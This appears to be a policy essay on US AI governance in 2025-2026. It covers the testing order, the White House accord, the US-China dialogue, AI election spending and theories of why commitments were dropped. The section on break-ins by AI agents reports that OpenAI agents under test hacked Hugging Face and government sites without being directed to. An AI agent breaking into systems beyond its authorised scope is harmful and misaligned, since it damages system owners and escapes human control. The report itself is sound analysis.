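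The order assigned the NSA director to decide, using classified tests, which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask the government whether a model it was still building would qualify. It could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The draft had allowed 90 days.

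The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order encouraged companies to give early access but did not require it. One clause ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lawfare read this as the drafters' answer to the charge that they were indirectly creating a licensing scheme.

Companies that took part might learn little about the government's tests. Officials would share results only "as appropriate" and had no deadline for replying. Wilson Sonsini, which advises technology companies, warned that developers could do little to challenge an NSA decision to classify a model as covered.

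Officials had until 1 August to work out the framework's details. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that they had finished and would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders could not see what companies would share or what the government would do if a model performed dangerously in a test.

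Biden's reporting requirement was stronger because companies could not refuse it. But under Trump's framework, officials could examine the model itself instead of relying on a company's report of its own tests. The NSA would also select models by their capabilities, which indicate danger more directly than the amount of computation used in training. Because the framework is voluntary, neither advantage applies if a company with a dangerous model declines to take part.

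### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into computer systems on its own;
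- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and deals with any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contained no penalties and assigned no federal agency to check compliance. Like the July 2023 pledges, it committed companies, not the government.

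Mondaq's *Leading Tech Firms Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that the companies making the 2023 pledges had promised to test their models without agreeing on a common set of tests. The 2026 accord did not specify a testing method or a common auditor either, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The outside auditor was the main advance on the 2023 pledges. But the auditor would report to the company's board, and none of the four layers required a company to tell the government what the auditor found. In 2023, the companies had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the earlier pledges, did not sign in 2026.

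Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had promised to press Congress for the authority to make the 2023 pledges "enduring". The accord's signatories were more tentative about legislation, writing that as the technology developed, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

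Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They would also have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

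The dates made compliance with the accord easier to check. From February 2027, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the committee has met. A company that misses a date risks embarrassment but no penalty, and it chooses its own auditor. Publicly traded companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the audit firms.

### The Super Intelligence Force

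On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The testing office became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 4 October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. The group was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report was due by 1 February 2027.

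The Force placed duties on officials but none on companies. Biden's 2023 order had also set up a White House council to coordinate AI policy, but Trump's stated purpose for the Force was narrower. He wanted it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI.

The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the autumn measures went in the opposite direction from the June order, because they left companies to police themselves, while the June order had given the government a chance to examine models. That is a fair description of the accord alone, but Trump signed the accord without withdrawing the June framework, so a company could be part of both.

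### The dialogue with China

AI received little attention when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When Xi visited Washington in September, AI was one of the main subjects. On 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI, and a direct channel for discussing serious incidents.

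Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

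Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) announced an action plan for the whole relationship, but the two governments had yet to write it.

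The September agreement had two participants and focused on incidents and testing, which made it narrower than the Bletchley and Paris declarations. It also dealt more directly with the security risks that the Paris text had left out. China's participation was apparently no obstacle this time, although Vance had warned in Paris against partnerships with authoritarian governments. Like the earlier declarations, the agreement depended on each government's willingness to continue.

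### How the new measures compare with the old ones

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Whom it binds | Closest earlier measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework | Ordered 2 June, finished by 3 August | Officials, but not companies | Reporting duty in the 2023 AI order | Voluntary, but officials can examine the model |
| Dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | Neither government, legally | Bletchley declaration | Two countries and a narrower subject |
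| White House accord | 29 September | Nobody, legally | Company pledges of July 2023 | Outside auditors, but no reports to the government |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Officials | White House council under the 2023 AI order | Aims to preserve America's lead |

Trump did not restore anything he had ended in 2025 to its original form. His measures were also no harder to remove than Biden's, since the next president could revoke the June order, dissolve the Force and let the dialogue lapse.

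### A testing office without a permanent head

While the administration was announcing new measures, its existing testing office, CAISSI, had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press investigation that ABC News published on 8 November as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The Commerce Department had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

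The office had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the agency, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hoped being closer to the President would bring the office more attention and money. Its budget was still $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

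These problems suggest that the administration had not fully returned to oversight. Examining frontier models requires experienced testers, and CAISI had most of the experience the government had built up since 2023. The June order moved the important decision of which models to cover to the NSA, whose work is mostly secret. Testing may therefore have continued without the public hearing about it, but in that case the public cannot judge whether it works.

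Trump's own statements were mixed. In September, he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" and signed an accord listing dangers that he had barely mentioned in 2025. That month he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI was almost entirely positive but had some negative sides that called for great care. He also rejected global regulation that could control or stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He seems to have come to accept that advanced AI was dangerous, but not that governments should restrict it.

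### More capable models

The new models of the spring best explain the June order. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, officials had a draft of the order ready by 21 May, and Trump signed the final version on 2 June. The order's contents also fit this explanation. It set up a partnership between the government, developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws, a likely response to a model that was unusually good at finding them.

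The evidence for the link comes mainly from lawyers interpreting the order for their clients, not from officials describing their own reasons. Models had also been improving throughout 2025, when the administration showed less interest in examining them before release. The new development in April was that a leading company considered its own model too dangerous to release, which gave officials worried about national security a concrete case to take to the President.

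Trump's change of position between 21 May and 2 June seems to have come from the people who spoke to him and from changes to the text, including the shorter period of access. The models were just as capable on both dates, so their capabilities do not explain why he hesitated in May.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Veja reported that OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government portal and several US government pages, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed.

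These incidents came too late to cause the June order. They probably had little influence on the August framework either, because Trump had already set its subject and deadline. They explain the accord much better. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed American government sites, according to the Associated Press, and Trump signed the accord four days later. In it, the companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes the recent incidents.

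The break-ins may also explain why AI moved up the agenda between the two summits with Xi. After July, both governments could imagine an agent from one country attacking a system in the other without anyone ordering it to, and a direct channel would help them avoid mistaking such an accident for an act of war. This is an inference from the order of events, but it fits Bessent's statement that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

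### The companies' own calls for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, 17 days before the accord. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating with other countries. The news agency ANI reported that Altman and Musk endorsed the essay.

The accord included outside evaluators, and the dialogue with China was a limited form of international cooperation. Neither contained an agreement to slow down. If Trump was responding to Amodei, he took up all of Amodei's proposals except the one that would delay a new model.

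The companies' influence is clearer over the whole year than in September alone. In May, Trump backed away from an order after Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks reportedly contacted him. In September, Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both signed the accord, which Zuckerberg called "a significant positive step". Both times, the administration went about as far as the most reluctant companies would accept. The break-ins had given the companies good reason to fear stricter rules if they offered nothing, which may explain why they changed their minds.

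### Voters and the midterm elections

Majorities of both parties had favoured regulation since 2023, so their support alone cannot explain why policy changed in 2026. The Annenberg surveys show only a small increase in Republican demand for regulation, and the second survey began around the time of the order or after it, so they provide little evidence that a sharp rise shortly before June caused the change. Most Republicans also wanted the United States to act independently of other countries on AI, so the dialogue with China was hardly a response to their views.

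The midterm elections took place on 3 November, after the administration had announced every measure except the December deadlines. Voters could still have influenced the administration before then, because politicians try to anticipate elections. Trump signed the accord five weeks before election day, when public anxiety about AI was growing. A voluntary agreement with famous executives was an easy way to reassure people, and the signatories wrote that they wanted to build trust with the public. Electoral worries may therefore have affected the accord's timing and publicity, even if the break-ins were the reason for it.

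Voters expressed their views most clearly on data centres. On election day, voters in ten states chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the limits applied only to large sites, such as those using more than 25 megawatts, or only for a fixed period. Others were stricter, including complete bans on data centres in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, which passed with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

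Ohio had about half of the measures. Its voters also elected the Democrat Sherrod Brown to the Senate over the Republican Jon Husted, whom Brown had called "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Other issues also mattered in that race, so Brown's victory is weaker evidence of public opinion on data centres than the local votes are.

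These votes are poor evidence that the public moved the administration towards testing models. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity, water, noise and land, and the June order and the accord addressed none of these. The timing does not support the link either. Governing reported that Monterey Park in California became the first American city to ban data centres by public vote in June, after officials had drafted Trump's order.

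AI as a whole was a minor issue in the elections. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cited a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centres tenth out of eleven issues, and several NBC exit polls in which they came last. Yet 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues major but must rank one last. Those who considered AI and data centres important were more likely to vote for Democrats, so the strongest pressure did not come from Trump's own side.

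The election results did not visibly change Trump's position. Sixteen days later, he was in Shenzhen arguing against global regulation, and the December meeting added dates to the accord but no penalties. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of them called for hearings or restrictions on AI. From January 2027 they can propose a larger budget for CAISSI and question officials about its unpublished research. They would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to impose duties on developers.

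## Rival explanations of the retreat

The order of events from 2023 to 2026 fits the claim that the priorities of those in power drove the retreat, but five other explanations also fit at least part of that order.

### The elite-priorities argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Most voters in both parties favoured regulating AI before, during and after the retreat.
2. Trump promised to revoke the 2023 AI order in December 2023, when polls still showed most Republicans in favour of it.
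3. He and his officials could end or reshape the commitments without Congress.
4. Republicans who disagreed did not care enough about AI to punish him.
5. In 2026 he returned to some oversight after companies announced more dangerous models and AI agents broke into computer systems, again without his own voters changing their minds first.

If all five hold, a government can drop its commitments while majorities of both parties still support them.

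This argument explains little unless the priorities were visible beforehand, because almost every government decision reflects the priorities of whoever made it. They were visible before the revocation, in Trump's promise and the Republican platform. The evidence is weaker for the other two steps of the retreat. Nobody had campaigned on refusing the Paris declaration or renaming the AISI, and until days before the renaming, officials reportedly still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name.

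The argument also does not explain why leaders had the priorities they did. Industry money or fear of China may have shaped those priorities, which would complete the argument rather than refute it. Either is a rival explanation only if it would have pushed any president the same way. The explanations make different predictions about the main events.

| Explanation | Three steps of 2025 | Senate vote on state AI laws | Britain's refusal in Paris | Return of 2026 |
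|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite priorities | Leaders drop what they do not value | Senators follow their own priorities | British leaders decide for their own reasons | Oversight returns when leaders see more danger |
| Routine repeal | Biden's work goes because it was Biden's | No prediction | Little to predict | Oversight returns only under new names |
| Industry money and access | Whatever companies dislike goes | The moratorium passes | Britain refuses if companies object | Measures stop where companies object |
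| Competition with China | Burdens go, but security tests stay | The moratorium passes | Britain sides with Washington | Nothing that might cost the American lead |
| Weak legal form | Any commitment can fall quickly | State laws survive | Refusal is cheap | New measures are easy to drop too |
| Party loyalty and low salience | Republican voters do not resist | Republican senators back Trump | No prediction | No need to return |

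### Routine repeal of a predecessor's orders

Trump revoked 77 other Biden actions along with the AI order, so a plausible motive is new presidents' habit of reversing their predecessors' policies. That would explain why he acted on his first day and gave no reason specific to AI. It might also explain the AISI's new name, since administrations like to rename offices they inherit.

The habit of undoing a predecessor's policies does not explain why Trump singled out the AI order a year before he took office, or why he at first spared Biden's orders on data centres and cybersecurity. At the Paris summit there was nothing of Biden's to repeal. The state laws that the moratorium would have blocked were not Biden's either, and some came from Republican legislatures. The same habit could have played a part in Britain, where Labour had replaced the Conservatives who hosted the Bletchley summit,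 but Labour kept their institute and continued to fund safety research.

The explanation fits the events of 2026 better than one might expect. Trump restored nothing under its old name, and he introduced the June order by attacking Biden's bureaucracy, as a president who objected mainly to a policy's author would. But the explanation does not account for why he returned to testing in June 2026 and not a year earlier.

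### Industry money and access

Company influence is clearest in the renaming of the institute, when Lutnick gave it a role that OpenAI had proposed. The evidence is weaker for the revocation of Biden's order, because Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, seven months after he promised to cancel it. Their endorsements cannot have prompted the promise, though they may have given him another reason to keep it. No public evidence shows that companies asked the administration to refuse to sign the Paris summit statement.

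The industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, did not exist during the retreat. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates. It started in August 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026), the month after the Senate voted down the moratorium. According to Citation Needed, its network wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. The fund therefore took up the cause that had just failed in the Senate.

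The super PAC had raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS's report on its first filing, including $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The network claimed to have raised $125 million that year, but outsiders cannot easily check this figure because the network includes a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. In the first quarter of 2026 the super PAC raised another $25 million, all from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, according to filings reviewed in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

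Other AI money went to the opposing side. Public First, a rival network founded by the former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports transparency rules for frontier developers and opposes overriding state laws. HR NEWS reported that Anthropic gave the network's non-profit arm $20 million on the condition that the money not go to elections.

By the end of June 2026 the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Almost half went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. One of the candidates there, Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Its network spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him. He lost by about four points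 to a candidate backed by the governor and the retiring congressman, so the effect of the money is hard to isolate.

Then both networks pulled back. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) described them as changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. His analysis of federal filings, which HR NEWS summarized, found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races.

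The final totals were over $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future backed. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates held safe seats.

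Reports that combine AI and cryptocurrency election spending can mislead. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry spent $64 million on its failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The combined figures therefore reveal little about AI spending alone.

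Donors also gave money outside these networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly for Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily for Republican campaigns. Some of this money supported causes other than AI.

All of this spending came after the three steps of the retreat, so it cannot have caused them, but it may still affect whether Congress repairs the damage. A fund can also influence legislators without spending anything, if they avoid a subject for fear of becoming its next target, and win records do not measure that effect. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to influence legislators this way.

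The money explanation fails most clearly on the Senate vote, when 99 senators voted to remove a moratorium that much of the industry wanted. It fits Britain's refusal only loosely, because a trade body welcomed the refusal but nobody has shown that companies asked for it. It fits the events of 2026 better, since no measure went further than companies would accept.

### Competition with China

The administration gave American leadership as the main reason for its AI policy. Competition with China explains both what officials dropped and what they kept. A government trying to outcompete a rival would remove burdens on its own companies, but it would still test models for uses in weapons and cyberattacks and examine the rival's products closely, as CAISI did.

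However, the rivalry with China predates Trump's return. Biden's officials restricted exports of advanced chips to China and justified requiring companies to report on their models partly by the military's growing use of AI. The Trump administration faced the same competitor but drew the opposite conclusion about reporting. The rivalry alone therefore cannot explain the change, which also depended on how each administration understood the rivalry.

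China signed the Paris declaration, which gave the United States a possible reason to refuse. But China had also signed the Bletchley declaration, alongside the United States and Britain, and in 2026 Trump agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing. Britain objected that the Paris declaration contained too little about national security. A government worried about China might well make that complaint, but Britain did not name China. In the Senate, supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China, but nearly all their colleagues voted to remove it.

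The best evidence for this explanation comes from May 2026, when Trump said he had postponed the testing order to protect the American lead. He signed a revised version twelve days later. Concern about China seems to have shaped the order's terms, including the shorter period of access, without preventing it.

Most Americans did not share the administration's ranking of these goals. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the reverse, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If competition drove the retreat, it was because leaders believed it mattered more, not because the public demanded it.

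### The weak legal form of the commitments

This explanation fits the events well. Neither the three steps of 2025 nor Britain's refusal needed a legislative vote, while state AI laws, which had a stronger legal form, survived.

But this explanation does not account for which commitments were dropped. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were weaker than the reporting duty, yet the administration renegotiated them and signed more. Trump also left Biden's memorandum on AI and national security in place at first.

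Congress could have written the commitments into law in 2023 or 2024, but legislators had other business that voters cared about more, so the commitments remained weak.

### Party loyalty and an issue that voters rank low

On this explanation, Trump could ignore Republican voters' views on AI because those voters cared more about other issues and would support his party anyway. The polls on how much AI mattered to voters, and on how much congressional staff thought it mattered, are consistent except when respondents choose from a list.

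Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) covers the first of these surveys. The others are a monthly question by Gallup (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), two surveys that Pew Research Center published as *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey Final Topline* (2026) and *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), and an exit poll that the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

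| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The biggest factor in next year's vote | Four other issues took 91% of answers | Newsmax |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | The country's most important problem, in people's own words | Computers and technology never above 1% | Gallup |
| April 2026 | Voters' top three issues, as congressional staff saw them | 6% of staff chose AI and data centres | Punchbowl News |
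| July 2026 | The one issue candidates should discuss, in people's own words | 2% named technology or AI | Pew Research Center |
| October 2026 | Issues that are very important to one's vote | AI at 44%, 11th of 16 | Pew Research Center |
| November 2026 | Crucial or major factors in one's vote | AI and data centres at 56% | Daily Caller News Foundation |

Hardly anyone brings up AI unprompted, but about half of voters call it important when a pollster asks about it. The unprompted answers are probably the better guide for a politician, since a voter who never thinks of AI without a prompt is unlikely to switch parties over it. AI regulation was among the most important factors in voting decisions in a September 2026 Emerson College poll, according to NDTV's *US Midterms*, but there too the pollster had chosen the issues.

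Politicians respond to what they believe voters care about. In the staff survey, only 7% of Democratic and 5% of Republican staff thought AI and data centres would be among voters' top three issues. They answered in the spring of 2026, around the time officials began drafting the testing order.

None of these polls dates from the months of the retreat. AI is unlikely to have mattered more to voters then, because the break-ins and most of the conflict over data centres came later. By October 2026, 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. It ranked ninth of the 16 issues among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican supporters.

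Low salience thus explains why the retreat did Trump no political harm, but not why he retreated, since he could have kept Biden's order just as safely. It also does not explain what happened in Britain, or why Trump returned to oversight in 2026, when few of his voters were demanding it.

Republicans' loyalty to Trump also had limits. Cruz said Trump liked the compromise on the moratorium, but Republican senators voted it down. In Pew's July survey, 44% of Republican voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote for Trump, while half said he was not much of a factor (Pew Research Center, 2026). Trump supported data centres, but 44% of Republican voters told Pew they disliked leaders who backed one in their area, while 14% liked them for it.

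### When presidents follow public opinion

Political scientists disagree about how often presidents do what voters want. Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts compared presidents' positions with opinion polls on 235 budget issues from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise's summary of their 2004 paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, presidents and the public agreed 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with two options. Agreement was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32% on defence spending and foreign aid. Canes-Wrone and Shotts concluded that presidents are more responsive on "doorstep issues", which people encounter in daily life.

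A president's popularity affected whether he followed public opinion only when an election was near. Presidents with approval of around 50 to 60% were then the most likely to take the popular side. A much more popular president could defy voters and still win, while one with much lower approval needed a major success to be re-elected and so had reason to choose the policy he thought would work, even if voters disliked it.

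Few people encounter frontier model testing in daily life, and the retreat began 21 months before the next national election. Going by these findings, Trump was unlikely to pay much attention to public opinion on AI safety in early 2025. Pew found that his approval fell from 47% shortly after he took office to 41% that June, but this should have made no difference with the election so far away.

The return to oversight fits this explanation less well. By the summer of 2026, the approaching election should have made Trump more responsive to voters, but his approval had dropped to 34%, which should have made him less so. If Canes-Wrone and Shotts are right about unpopular presidents, the June order probably reflected what officials thought necessary more than what voters wanted. Data centres are clearly an issue that people encounter in their everyday lives, yet Trump kept supporting them against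 the wishes of most voters.

These comparisons are loose. The study covered budgets, and its reasoning about elections applies to presidents who can run again, which the Constitution bars Trump from doing. Trump also did not fit Thrower's finding that unpopular presidents revoke fewer orders. He was revoking Biden's orders in record numbers when 51% of Americans already disapproved of him.

In *The Myth of Presidential Representation*, Wood found that presidents show little responsiveness of any kind to public opinion, contrary to several major studies. If Wood is right, a president who ignores majority opinion on AI is behaving normally, and the retreat needs less explanation than it seems to.

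In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared four theories of who shapes US policy in general: that policy follows the majority of voters, that economic elites dominate, that interest groups represent citizens roughly equally, and that business groups prevail among those groups (quoted in Econlib, 2014). Their data covered 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, measured the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

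Gilens and Page found that the views of median-income citizens, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. When they also accounted for affluent citizens and interest groups, the independent effect of median-income citizens fell almost to zero, while the effects of the other two groups remained strong. Even changes that about 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time, partly because the American system makes any change difficult.

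Critics pointed out that median-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups' majorities disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns (2015) argued that because the groups usually agree, ordinary citizens can get the policies they want even if politicians listen only to the rich. Others doubted that a statistical model could separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so similar.

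The study supports the general idea that majority opinion has little influence on policy by itself, but it does not show that rich people caused the retreat on AI. Its affluent citizens were the top tenth of earners, most of whom are far less wealthy than Musk or Andreessen, and nobody has shown that this group wanted less AI regulation than everyone else. The bias towards the status quo normally protects existing policy from change, but it did not protect the commitments of 2023 and 2024 because one person could undo most of them.

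### What follows from a single case

The United States retreated from its AI commitments in early 2025 even though the public was not polarized, so polarization is not necessary for such a retreat. But voters had already divided somewhat by party over Biden's order. In July 2024, support for repealing it was 20 points higher among Republicans. The case therefore does not show that a president would act the same way if there were no partisan divide at all.

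The US retreat alone cannot show whether leaders' priorities are the *main* threat to commitments. That would require comparing how often commitments are dropped when leaders change but voters agree with how often they are dropped when voters have divided. The three steps of 2025 count as one case, because one administration took them all within five months. That administration was also unusual in revoking far more of its predecessor's orders than others had. Britain might serve as a second case, but it is unclear whether its leaders acted independently.

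Another problem is that retreats that never happen go unnoticed, and broad agreement may have prevented some of them. The state laws that survived the Senate vote are one possible example.

The case also cannot rule out that sorting might do harm after a retreat, by making it last. When Trump returned to testing in 2026, most of his own voters favoured tests, so they gave him no reason to hesitate. A Republican president whose voters had come to see testing as a Democratic cause would risk angering them by doing the same. Reversing a retreat through Congress would also be harder, because most bills need some support from both parties in the Senate.

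An example with invented numbers shows how much polarization could matter. Suppose a change of president brings a retreat half the time, whatever voters think, and the retreat lasts two years if the public agrees but eight if it has polarized. The expected loss of oversight is then one year with an agreeing public and four years with a polarized one. Polarization accounts for three of those four years, even though leaders started every retreat.

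AI could become as partisan an issue as climate policy. In Pew's October survey, 66% of voters backing Democrats called the environment and climate policy very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those backing Republicans. AI is far less divisive, but most Democrats and most Republicans already disagree about coordinating AI rules with other countries. A future Republican president might therefore find it harder to sign another Bletchley declaration than to strengthen domestic testing.

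The opposite case is that leaders can end a testing programme in a day, while partisan sorting among voters takes years. In a fast-moving field, even a short gap in testing may coincide with the release of a dangerous model. Someone who expects the greatest dangers soon should therefore worry more about the next president's priorities, though sorting is the greater concern if oversight will be needed for decades.

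### Courting officials or rousing voters

Supporters of AI commitments have limited time and money, and the best way to use them depends on which explanation is right. One argument for courting officials is that only a few people made the decisions. Trump changed his mind about the testing order twice in the spring of 2026, and conversations with a handful of advisers and executives seem to have mattered more than any poll. National security arguments helped the AISI continue its work after safety arguments had stopped helping. Persuading a few dozen people also takes less time and money than persuading millions, and it avoids the speeches and advertisements that could turn AI into a party issue.

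This approach has a serious weakness, because opponents can use it too. Access helped opponents postpone the order in May before it helped produce the order in June, and companies will usually have more access than campaigners. Progress can also be lost when officials leave. The Commerce Department dismissed one director of its testing office within days of hiring him, and anyone who had spent months winning him over would have had to start again.

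The argument for rousing voters is that broad support for regulation does not protect it unless people feel strongly. Majorities favoured regulation for three years, but that did not save the reporting duty. Politicians paid attention where people felt strongly. Parents and musicians helped defeat the moratorium, and towns voted to restrict data centres. Miller and colleagues reported that after the midterms, the Democratic senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests". The architects of state AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in the House.

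"Nothing" is a slight overstatement, since broad agreement at least meant that Trump could return to testing without defying his own supporters. The greater difficulty is that voters in the two parties may not come to feel equally strongly about AI. It already matters more to Democratic voters, and Democrats campaigned in 2026 against the industry's Republican donors. If Democrats make AI their own issue, Republican leaders may tell their voters to oppose whatever Democrats propose.

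So far that has not happened to support for regulation. In Georgia, one of the most closely contested states, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats said in October that the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to companies, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). On child safety and data centres, too, voters of both parties can feel strongly about AI. But when a frontier model is not required to undergo a test, voters see no effect unless something goes wrong.
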